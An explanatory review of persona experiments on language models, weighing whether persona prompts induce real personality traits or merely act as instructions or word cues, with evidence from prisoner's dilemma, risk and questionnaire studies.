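# Telling Trait Effects from Instruction-Following and Wording Effects in Persona Experiments on Language Models

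## How a persona experiment works and why its result is ambiguous

In a persona experiment, researchers give a language model a persona prompt, which is text telling it to answer or act as a person with stated characteristics. They then give the model a task and check whether the prompt changes its choices. Social scientists run these experiments to pilot surveys and simulate human subjects. Engineers run them to learn whether the personalities of AI agents affect how well a team of them works. Researchers usually conclude that a personality trait caused the change, for instance that agreeableness makes models cooperate. The change is often large and easy to reproduce, but its cause is harder to establish because a persona prompt affects a model in several ways at once.

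The standard design has four parts: a persona prompt, a task, a comparison condition, and a measured difference in choices. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) used an early version, in which GPT-3.5 took on one of five roles (cooperative, competitive, altruistic, selfish or a control) before playing two economic games. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) used a fuller one. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 first took a 44-item personality questionnaire, which scored them from 1 to 5 on each of five traits. Each model then played ten-round games against five fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The baseline prompt contained only the rules, while the persona prompt also listed the model's own trait scores. Finally, the researchers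 replaced one score at a time with a 1 or a 5. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated in 0% of rounds against every opponent. Changing any other score had little effect, and the researchers concluded that agreeableness was the dominant factor.

A baseline with no persona is a weak comparison because the two prompts differ not only in the trait but also in length and in whether they include a character at all. A control persona unrelated to the trait, such as a reworded "helpful assistant", measures how much the answers shift with any change of prompt. In older models, that shift could be large. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' choices in moral dilemmas.

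Newer models are mostly steadier. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered four current models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens. The researchers rewrote the prompt in 37 ways and, separately, appended 31 sentences that should not affect the choice, such as one saying that a financial advisor would review the answer. They estimated the sure payment at which each model was indifferent between the two options. With the most deviant fifth of the variants excluded, that payment moved by 0.004 tokens or less in GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by about 0.9 tokens in Claude Opus 5. A control persona may well show almost no movement in a current model, but a plain gamble is an easy case, so researchers can find out only by running the control.

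### Traits written as adjectives

Most persona experiments take their traits from the Big Five, the dominant scheme in personality psychology. Its dimensions are openness (intellectual curiosity versus conventionality), conscientiousness (organization versus carelessness), extraversion (sociability versus reserve), agreeableness (cooperation versus antagonism) and neuroticism (emotional volatility versus stability). The scheme is based largely on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that everyday language has words for the important differences between people. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg listed 70 adjectives in opposed pairs, such as silent and talkative, and factor analysis of people's ratings of one another on such words recovers the five dimensions.

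Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, extended this list to 104 adjectives and used it to write prompts. They added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait. They also used a questionnaire to check whether the model had adopted the persona, which is called a manipulation check.

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) follows the recipe with seven adjective pairs per trait. Its low-agreeableness prompt, at level 2 of 9, describes the agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful, very cold, very harsh, very unsympathetic". Some of these words, like "cold", describe a general manner, while others, like "uncooperative", nearly describe an act. This mixture is harmless in a questionnaire, where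 the adjectives are only used to sort people, but it becomes a problem when the task is to cooperate or not.

### A game that shares its words with the persona

That task is usually the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and their points depend on both choices. Sakai and colleagues used the common values, with the row player's points first in each cell:

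| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Yet if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. When the same pair plays many rounds, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection, so cooperating may earn more points in the long run.

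The model receives the game as text, and in a typical prompt, which *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints in full, the two moves are called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the low-agreeableness prompt adds "You are very uncooperative", it nearly names the move to choose. A second version in the same paper keeps every payoff but renames the moves, so that defecting is described as exploiting the other person "for personal gain". That description is close to a dictionary definition of "selfish", which is also in the low-agreeableness prompt.

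Sakai and colleagues used numbers instead of the adjectives in their prompt. This weakens the overlap but does not remove it, because the textbooks a model is trained on include cooperativeness in the meaning of "agreeableness".

The human evidence for a trait explanation is mixed. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites work by Kagel and McGee in which agreeable people cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also cites Lönnqvist and colleagues, who compared games for real and hypothetical money and found that personality predicted choices only when the money was real. The traits that mattered were low neuroticism and high openness. A language model plays for hypothetical points, so these studies give no clear reason to expect agreeableness to determine its moves, let alone to drive cooperation to zero even against an opponent who always cooperates.

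### Five routes from prompt to choice

The cooperation rate alone cannot identify why a persona changed a model's behavior. Suppose five models each cooperate in 70 of 100 single rounds under a control persona and in 10 of 100 under the low-agreeableness persona, but the drop has a different cause in each model.

The prompt has given one model a disposition to put less weight on what other players receive. It defects because defecting gives a better result once their losses count for little. The same change would also affect its behavior in situations unrelated to this game.

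Another model treats "uncooperative" as an instruction not to cooperate and follows it, as it would follow an instruction to answer in French. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) acknowledges that a persona experiment could not rule out this explanation of its results. The description of the agreeable persona read "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and one of the outcomes was whether the model went along with a group. Because the description overlaps with that outcome, Bose reports the persona results as effects of a particular instruction and makes no claim about a trait.

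Word association could also produce the result, without the model adopting a character or following an instruction. A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and "uncooperative" and "selfish" may raise the probability of "Defect". This is lexical leakage, an effect caused by words in the persona that match, or are closely associated with, words in the task or its options. The names of the moves can affect a model's choices even without a persona. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play with no persona. When asked for a move without any reasoning, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round. They no longer cooperated every time when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", although the payoffs were the same.

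A model can also respond to the seven adjectives with a caricature, playing the persona as an exaggerated stereotype, such as a storybook villain, beyond what the situation calls for. An ordinary disagreeable person might well keep cooperating with a partner who has cooperated nine times in a row, because doing so benefits them, whereas the caricature defects. Keluskar and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own prompt, whose adjectives may mix disagreeableness with hostility.

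The last of the five models infers what the study is about. A personality description followed by a famous game looks like an experiment on personality and cooperation, so the model produces the expected result. Psychologists call features that reveal a study's purpose demand characteristics, which *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) traces to a 1962 paper by Orne. The resulting change in behavior is a demand effect. The danger may be smaller in people than many assume. *Can Humans Detect AI?* cites a test with over 12,000 people in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results.

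Some language models are far more responsive. Bose reran the Asch conformity experiment, in which a subject judges the length of a line after hearing several others give a plainly wrong answer. The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so in 83.3% of the critical trials when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly changed their answers, so not all models are susceptible. Bose adds that the name "Asch" may itself have acted as an instruction, in which case the model was obeying it.

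More data, even a thousand rounds each, would measure the five invented models' rates of 70% and 10% more precisely but would not show what causes the drop in each model. In a real model the causes can also mix, with part of a 60-point drop coming from the wording and part from something more general.

Renaming the moves removes only one of the causes. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, called the moves "Option A" and "Option B" and gave each player a one-line persona, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They then multiplied all the payoffs, which were penalties to minimize, by constants from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't change the strategic problem. When no penalty in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one, but at larger scales Claude and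 Gemini reversed. Neither a selfish disposition nor simple obedience predicts that pattern. Part of it may come from the prompts, since the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but told the player to maximize a reward.

### What would count as a trait effect

Defining a trait effect by what it should do outside the original experiment resolves this ambiguity. A trait effect is a change in choices that comes from an induced general disposition. It has three testable properties: it persists when the prompt is reworded, extends to tasks the prompt does not mention, and leaves unrelated choices unchanged.

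For rewording, the experimenter writes a neutral paraphrase that keeps the intended meaning of the trait description but drops loaded words and words that name the behavior being measured. Keluskar and colleagues replaced their adjectives with "direct, candid, independent-minded" and similar terms, and the effect shrank by different amounts in different models. In the invented example, the model driven by word association should again cooperate in about 70 rounds once "uncooperative" is removed and the moves have neutral labels.

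A held-out task avoids the persona's vocabulary and the behaviors it states, but the trait should still affect the response. For agreeableness, the task might be to answer a colleague's request to swap shifts at short notice. If the model is only following the instruction "do not cooperate in the game", that instruction doesn't apply here, and the model should answer as it does under the control persona.

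The test of unrelated choices checks for spillover, which is a change in choices that the trait should not affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switch a simulated user between high and low appetite for risk, then ask which of two phone cases the user would pick, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The cases have the same price, fit and grip, so the answer should not depend on risk. A model playing a stereotyped risk-taker may still choose tangerine. Ren and colleagues point out that a model that ignored the persona would pass this test perfectly. Stability therefore counts as success only if the same persona still changes the choices it should, such as the choice between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales.

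Demand effects are the hardest to exclude with neutral paraphrases and held-out tasks. A model could infer from a neutral paraphrase that the study is about agreeableness, then give agreeable or disagreeable answers in a held-out task too. Hiding the study's purpose makes this inference harder but not impossible.

The definition is also purely behavioral. It specifies what pattern of choices a prompt must produce, not whether the model has a personality. Following an account of validity from psychology, Lin explains that the stronger claim requires the attribute to exist in the system and changes in it to cause the changes in the score. A model can endorse "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established either for language models. Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities that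 researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. A model that passed all three tests might have something worth calling a trait, or it might be simulating a person very consistently. The distinction may not matter much for predicting what an agent will do under a given prompt.

### Two measures of a change in choices

The simplest way to report a persona effect is as the difference between two percentages. Researchers also regularly use two other measures because they work better near 0% and 100%, or can handle more than two options.

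The log-odds of an option is the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, define a persona effect as the change in this quantity when one attribute of the persona changes and the question stays the same. For the invented example, where cooperation falls from 70% to 10%:

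shift in log-odds = ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.70/0.30) = −2.197 − 0.847 = −3.04

The minus sign means a move away from cooperating. In plain odds, cooperation has become about 21 times less likely relative to defection.

Total variation distance compares two whole distributions of choices. It adds up the absolute differences in probability over all the options and halves the sum:

total variation distance = ½ × (|0.10 − 0.70| + |0.90 − 0.30|) = 0.60

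The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With two options, it equals the absolute difference in the probability of choosing either one. Ren and colleagues treat an unrelated choice as sensitive to the persona when the distance exceeds 0.15. They compute it separately for each order and labeling of the options before averaging, so that a shift toward tangerine in one format cannot cancel a shift toward pewter in another.

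The two measures can disagree sharply. If a persona raises an option's probability from 98% to 99.9%, the log-odds shift is 3.01, almost as large as in the invented example, but the total variation distance is only 0.019. Log-odds can shift a lot even when a choice was already nearly certain, while total variation distance shows whether the choices themselves changed. Log-odds also require probabilities above zero. Zhou and colleagues worked with open models, so they could read the probabilities directly. If a study only counts answers and finds no cooperation, the log-odds of cooperation are minus infinity, and the study has to add a small constant to its counts or use total variation distance instead.

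## The view that persona prompts induce real traits

Many researchers think a persona prompt gives the model a trait, which then affects its choices much as it would affect a person's. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes chatbot personality as something researchers can reliably test and precisely shape.

A trait in this sense is a latent disposition, a quantity that influences many kinds of behavior but that nobody observes directly. Psychologists infer agreeableness, for example, because people who trust others also tend to forgive easily and rarely start arguments. If a prompt sets such a quantity in a model, a stronger prompt should have a stronger effect, and different tests should agree on how much of the trait the model has. The effect should also appear mainly in behavior related to that trait. Experiments on larger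 models have confirmed all three predictions.

### Testing the test

The most thorough evidence comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025; preprint 2023). They write that models can "mimic" human traits, and they call the models' traits "synthetic". They claim that personality tests can measure something consistent in a model's output, which is a weaker claim than that the model has a personality in the human sense.

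Psychologists validate a questionnaire by looking at how answers vary across many people, so the researchers first needed many simulated respondents from each model. They took 50 short biographies from a set of dialogues, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", and combined each with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the answer scale. This produced 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each prompt began "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description". The researchers did not assign any traits at this stage.

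Every respondent rated 419 statements, each in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Of these, 300 came from the main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, with 60 for each Big Five trait. Another 44 came from the Big Five Inventory (BFI), a shorter test from a different research tradition. The rest came from 11 scales for related qualities, such as aggression and creativity.

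The researchers then checked three properties of the scores:

- Reliability is the consistency of answers within a scale. A respondent who agrees with one statement about trusting people should agree with the others. The best-known measure, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1, and the researchers required at least 0.70 on it and on two similar measures.
- Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same trait. Respondents with high IPIP-NEO agreeableness should also have high BFI agreeableness, with a correlation of at least 0.60.
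- Discriminant validity is the separation of different traits. IPIP-NEO agreeableness should correlate much less with BFI extraversion than with BFI agreeableness. The researchers required an average gap of at least 0.40 between same-trait and cross-trait correlations.

In GPT-4o, for example, same-trait correlations averaged 0.90 and cross-trait correlations 0.42, so the gap was 0.48 and the model passed. The 18 models varied widely:

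| Model | Trained to follow instructions? | Same-trait correlation | Gap to cross-trait correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Yes | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

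All six base models, which were trained only to predict text, failed. Among the twelve models also trained to follow instructions, the larger ones generally did better. Convergent validity is not enough, as GPT-3.5 Turbo shows. Its scores on the two tests agreed closely, but its scores on different traits also rose and fell together, so the tests may have been measuring something broader than five separate traits.

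Scores on the 11 additional scales mostly followed human patterns in the larger instruction-tuned models. For instance, higher agreeableness scores went with lower aggression scores, and conscientiousness in Flan-PaLM 540B correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement.

### Turning a trait up and down

The researchers then added trait adjectives to the biographies. At level 7 of 9, the extraversion prompt ended "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." At level 4, the list began "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent." Five traits at nine levels, combined with the 50 biographies, gave 2,250 prompts.

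Questionnaire scores followed the prompted levels closely. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the score averaged at least 0.80. The median agreeableness score of Flan-PaLM 540B rose from 1.23 at the lowest level to 4.69 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Traits that the prompt did not mention moved much less, although conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat. When the researchers set all five traits to extremes at once, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. Flan-PaLM 8B barely shifted in this test, with agreeableness rising only from 2.88 to 3.52.

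All of this evidence came from questionnaires, and the researchers worried that one set of questionnaire answers might only predict another. So they had four models write social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts and scored the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a tool that estimates personality from text. The questionnaire scores correlated with the personality estimated from the posts at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This is the strongest result in the framework for defenders of the trait view, because writing a post is different from rating statements about oneself.

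### Agreeableness in games

Game experiments extend the case to the choices models make. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane. At each of 500 steps, each agent decided where to move and whether to cooperate with its neighbors in a prisoner's dilemma. Its persona was a random score between 0 and 1 for each Big Five trait, with a note that 0 meant a low level, 0.5 the level of a typical human and 1 a high level.

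When agents could see their latest encounter with each neighbor, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at r = 0.55, which suggests that it accounted for about 30% of the variation in cooperation among agents. Neuroticism correlated with cooperation at −0.23, and extraversion correlated with distance moved at 0.58. In an earlier version of the experiment, run with people, extraverted participants also moved more and agreeable ones moved less. Hishiki and colleagues take this partial match as support for their model.

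Adding a personality section to the prompt also lowered the population's cooperation rate from 83.4% to 26.0%, even though the average agent had average traits. The researchers attribute the drop to a few disagreeable or neurotic agents spreading distrust. However, the comparison prompt had no personality section, so the drop could also come from mentioning personality at all. Testing a population in which every agent scored 0.5 would help separate the two explanations.

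In the experiment by Sakai and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated at the lowest agreeableness score, but the prompt paired each score with a sentence describing it. The sentence for low agreeableness read "You are highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational." The prompt described the models' own scores of about 4.2 as "generally cooperative and trusting" and a score of 5 as "highly cooperative and trusting". It also asked for choices that "feel natural and authentic to your personality profile".

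High agreeableness made GPT-4o cooperate more with opponents who always defected or moved at random, which fits a disposition well, though the effect on GPT-5 was smaller. Sakai and colleagues conclude that personality biases decisions but does not fully determine them. The effect of low agreeableness looks much less like a bias. Over ten rounds against an opponent who copies the player's last move, constant defection earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. The models did not know the opponent's strategy, but a self-interested player would have had reason to try cooperating at least once.

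Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, found a similar split using the Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme that academic personality researchers generally reject. Llama-3.2-3B cooperated in 76.4% of rounds when playing "Feeling" types and in 21.7% when playing "Thinking" types. The other three Myers-Briggs dimensions each changed the rate by less than six percentage points. Before the games, the personas gave the expected answer to 95.6% of test questions about thinking versus feeling. Qiu concludes that the choices came from "stable intrinsic priors". The test answers show that the model could apply the description consistently, which it would also do if it were following an instruction.

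Cooperation does not always follow the assigned traits. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* compared 20 characters in a game with the same payoffs as the usual prisoner's dilemma. The characters designed to be trusting and altruistic were among the most cooperative. But the "analytical" group had the least mutual cooperation, less than the self-interested group, which the researchers had defined by low agreeableness. The analytical group had only two characters, one of them a gambler, so this is weak evidence against the trait view. The model also mattered a great deal, since two of the four cooperated almost regardless of character.

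Some support comes from work that changes a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), steering models toward agreeableness made them easier to exploit and less likely to lie.

### Do the answers contain five traits?

The trait view assumes that a personality test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* and found that it did not hold.

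The researchers first tested the models without personas. People who agree that they are extraverted usually disagree that they are introverted, but the models often agreed with both kinds of statement. After the researchers reversed the scoring of the opposed statements, the two kinds should have had equal averages. The averages differed by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and by 0.6 for GPT-4, which was still a larger gap than 89% of human respondents had.

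The researchers then gave each model 100 short biographies, such as that of a vegan who practices yoga and works in marketing, and a 60-item Big Five test. They looked for groups of items whose answers varied together. In human data, these groups match the five traits, but none of the three models produced that structure. On a standard index of how well a five-trait model fits the answers, where 0.95 or more counts as acceptable, GPT-4 scored at most 0.58. Human answers to a related questionnaire also fell short, at 0.71.

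Yet GPT-4's reliability looked excellent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.90. Alpha can be high even when a scale does not measure a single trait, and it rises with the number of items. For items with equal variances:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. With 60 items per trait, as in the IPIP-NEO, an average correlation of only 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.87. Sühr and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should show that the five-trait structure fits before interpreting reliability scores.

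The reply that better models do show the structure is only partly supported. Serapio-García and colleagues ran an exploratory version of this analysis on the IPIP-NEO and found that more than 72% of items belonged to the expected trait in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral Instruct. But Flan-PaLM 540B is older than GPT-4, so newness alone does not explain the advantage, and the questionnaire was five times as long. The criterion was also looser, because an item counted if it was linked to the right trait, even if it was linked to others too. In GPT-4o, the recovered extraversion factor correlated at only 0.41 with the ordinary extraversion score, while the correlation for openness was 0.90.

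The biographies Sühr and colleagues used may also not give a model enough information to vary five traits independently, since they contain only a few lines about diet and work. Their result is therefore weak evidence about prompts that assign traits directly. Repeating their analysis on a current model, with both biographies and trait adjectives, would provide better evidence than either study.

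### What an obedient reader would also produce

Much of this evidence would look the same if the model had no disposition and were simply following the persona prompt as an instruction.

Such a reader would produce the graded response by choosing a more extreme rating for "extremely unkind" than for "a bit unkind". Its answers to the two questionnaires would also agree. One includes the statement "I value cooperation over competition" and the other asks about someone who "Likes to cooperate", and the prompt "I'm uncooperative" implies an answer to both.

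Instruction-following can also explain trait-specific effects in games. In the prompt that Sakai and colleagues used, only the agreeableness sentence mentions cooperation, competition or self-interest, so only that sentence gives guidance on whether to cooperate. The extraversion sentence is about solitude and company, and the conscientiousness sentence is about planning. Qiu describes the thinking–feeling dimension as a trade-off between maximizing utility and interpersonal harmony, which is close to a description of the game itself.

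The social media result is less decisive than it appears, because the model wrote its posts with the persona still in the prompt. In people, a correlation between questionnaire answers and posts suggests a shared cause within the person, but in the models the shared cause could be the prompt, which may be why the correlation is higher than in people. Some of the prompt's vocabulary may also have carried over into the posts. "Depressed" and "nervous" were among the most frequent words in Flan-PaLM 540B's highly neurotic posts, and both are on the list of adjectives that the researchers used to build prompts. The researchers suggested that bias in the training data might explain why posts written with very low openness expressed conservative politics, but their list of low-openness adjectives includes "socially conservative".

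The effect of training supports the same conclusion. Base models failed the validity tests at every size, and Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following also help models emulate personality. A defender of the trait view can accept this and argue that instructions may be how a model acquires a disposition, just as an actor may need direction before inhabiting a role.

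That defense depends on the model going beyond what the prompt describes, and some results suggest that it can. Most of the 50 biographies say nothing direct about personality, though a few include lines such as "I'm usually very shy". Larger models given these biographies still scored consistently across two personality questionnaires. In Hishiki and colleagues' simulation, the persona gave only trait names and scores, yet extraverted agents moved farther, as extraverted people had. Neuroticism is more revealing because the agents and the people differed. Neurotic people often switched between cooperating and defecting, while neurotic agents switched slightly less than others and withdrew from their neighbors. In the paper's worked example, an agent with a neuroticism score of 0.8 defects and explains, "Given my high neuroticism, I am anxious about being exploited." That behavior fits the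 common idea of a neurotic person better than what the neurotic participants did.

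## The view that a persona is an instruction, stated or guessed

Many persona prompts describe the choice that the experiment measures. On the instruction view, this is enough to explain the results, because developers train chat models to do what a prompt asks.

The instruction may also be unstated, as when a demand effect leads the model to guess the expected result and produce it. In both cases, the researcher learns how readily the model follows instructions but little about how personality affects choices.

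Orders and dispositions can produce the same average behavior, but that behavior should vary with circumstances in different ways. A cautious person turns down a large risk but may accept a tiny one when the prize is big enough, whereas an order to play it safe means refusing both. A persona that works as an order should therefore make a model less sensitive to the stakes.

### A risk persona that outweighs the risk

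Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play companies in a race to develop AI. In every round, each company chooses Safe development, which moves it forward by 1 unit, or Unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more points that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, and nine on average. The company furthest ahead at the end wins 100 points, but it may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned:

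chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner that played Unsafe in half of its rounds would face a 5%, 30% or 45% chance of losing everything.

The persona described the company's executive at one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points in GPT-5-nano, 81.6 in Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 in GPT-5.6 Terra; four other models fell in between. In an earlier experiment with the two-player game, 341 human participants first chose among gambles with real rewards, which gave each a risk score from 0 to 5. The scores had almost no relation to how often they later played Unsafe (r = −0.015), and average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% at every score.

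Pham and colleagues conclude that a risk persona acts as a "policy prompt". The persona stays in the prompt throughout the race and changes the decision, whereas the human score describes a person before the game begins.

The contrast with people is weaker evidence than it appears, because the figure for people is a correlation with a measured preference, while the figure for models is the effect of an assigned role. People assigned the role of a reckless executive might well change their behavior by 80 points too. A choice among a few gambles is also a rough measure of a person's attitude to risk, and measurement error weakens correlations. The researchers call the comparison exploratory.

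Better evidence comes from how little the actual risk mattered to one of the models. In races with three to five companies, the share of Unsafe decisions was as follows:

| Risk persona | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Two most cautious levels | 7% | 3% |
| Two middle levels | 38% | 95% |
| Two boldest levels | 58% | 99% |

These figures combine all three levels of maximum risk. If each level supplied a third of the decisions, the cautious GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe at most 9% of the time even when the maximum risk was only 10%. When three companies all play Safe for nine rounds, each ends with about 36 points, including its third of the prize, but at that risk a company that switched to Unsafe throughout would have a 90% chance of at least 110 points and a 10% chance of nothing. The bold GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe at least 97% of the time even when a winner that had always played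 Unsafe had a 90% chance of losing everything.

A disposition could also produce this pattern, but only if it were so strong that the odds no longer affected the decision, and it would then be hard to distinguish from an instruction. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe play, by contrast, rose in steps and stayed far from 100%. This fits either a change in how the model weighs risk or an instruction that a small model follows unevenly.

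Bose found the same insensitivity in a test of reciprocity. A scripted peer either did or did not do gpt-oss-120B an unrequested favor, then asked it for something burdensome. The agreeable persona always complied and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not the peer had done the favor. Bose calls this persona dominance and left the experiment out of the main results because it no longer measured reciprocity.

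### How orders and circumstances get into a persona

Researchers rarely mean to put instructions in a persona, but they tend to do so because stating an intention reliably changes a model's behavior.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, needed agents with different attitudes to risk to study how partners compromise. Each agent, run by Llama-3.3-70B, first foraged alone for 120 rounds, choosing among nine locations. Location L earned the agent L × L points, but higher-numbered locations were closer to a predator, and the agent lost 10 points if attacked. It had to learn the chance of an attack from experience.

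The personas drew on the theory of planned behavior, in which attitudes, social norms and a sense of control shape a person's intentions, and intentions lead to action. Most paired an attitude with an intention, such as "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option." None mentioned foraging or predators, but every round of this task involves risk, so that sentence applies to every choice the agent makes.

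To measure the effect, the researchers estimated an exponent, θ, for each agent, which values a reward at its points raised to the power θ. At θ = 1 the agent is risk-neutral, and a reward of 81 is worth 81 times as much as a reward of 1. At 0.33 it is worth only about 4 times as much, so the distant locations lose their appeal. At 1.4 it is worth about 470 times as much.

| Sentence in the persona | Average θ |
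|---|---|
| "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the safer option." | 0.00 |
| "You believe the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff." | 0.33 |
| "You weigh risk and safety about equally, with no strong intention either way." | 0.70 |
| "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option." | 1.40 |
| No persona | 0.65 |

All 100 agents given the "safer option" persona or an even more cautious one chose location 1 in every round, for a total of 12,000 choices. Location 1 gives only one point, and people playing the game averaged about 11 points a round. A cautious person would presumably have tried location 2 at least once.

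But the same table shows Llama failing to follow a persona. The persona described an agent that seeks the highest average payoff. Such an agent should have a θ near 1. Llama's was 0.33, more cautious than with no persona, and Okada and colleagues ended up using this persona as their risk-averse one.

The researchers also tried two other kinds of persona. Labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" steered θ just as well, from 0.00 to 1.35, but the researchers preferred their own sentences because these also specify what the agent intends to do. Statements based on the Big Five covered a narrower range, from 0.07 to 0.92, and the researchers objected that these statements also shifted the estimates of how agents learn. The researchers' own sentences shifted the estimated learning rate at least as much, although agents that never leave location 1 provide little data for estimating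 it.

Supplying the intention in the prompt is a sensible way to build agents with different tastes for risk, but it is close to the worst way available to learn about traits. If a trait affects behavior through an intention, a prompt that supplies the intention skips the step the trait was supposed to explain. The Big Five statements leave more of that step to the model. They still moved θ by 0.85, which counts against the idea that only an explicit order can change a model's choices.

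A persona can also change the player's situation. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a slot machine with unknown odds and let it bet or stop in each of up to 50 rounds. The personas differed in social class, but also in money and in purpose:

| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
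| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

Dubedy argues that the model reproduced prospect theory without instruction. According to this theory, people take more risks when they see themselves as facing losses than when they see themselves as facing gains. But the rich persona was instructed to avoid unnecessary risk, which includes playing a slot machine, and it placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions.

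Dubedy replies that the prompts do not prescribe the details. The poor persona's goal does not require it to play 34 times as long as the rich one, or to label its strategy risk-seeking in about 85% of rounds. That is true, but any short instruction leaves details open. Someone told to take calculated risks at a slot machine still has to decide how many to take.

There was also little sign of calculation. The poor persona's estimate of the risk barely changed during a session (its rank correlation with the round number was 0.032), even though one of the three machines lost 65% of the time. Because class, balance and goal always changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Swapping the rich and poor personas' goals would at least separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of wealth.

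### Orders that models did not follow

*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) found that explicit personas often don't work well, although they should if personas were nothing but orders. The study tested six models on 480 positions from Ludo, a board game in which players roll a die to bring four pieces home and can capture opponents' pieces or shelter on safe squares. Many of the positions force a choice between two of these aims. Each model faced every position with no persona and as an aggressive, greedy, cautious or unforgiving player.

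Jain and Kumar scored how far each persona moved behavior in the intended direction, with 1 as a perfect match. Most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5. Only two were high, 0.93 for the aggressive persona in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.83 for the greedy one in Qwen-Plus. The researchers suggest that the greedy persona had the strongest effects because it sets a concrete goal, advancing toward home, while the others describe a vague style.

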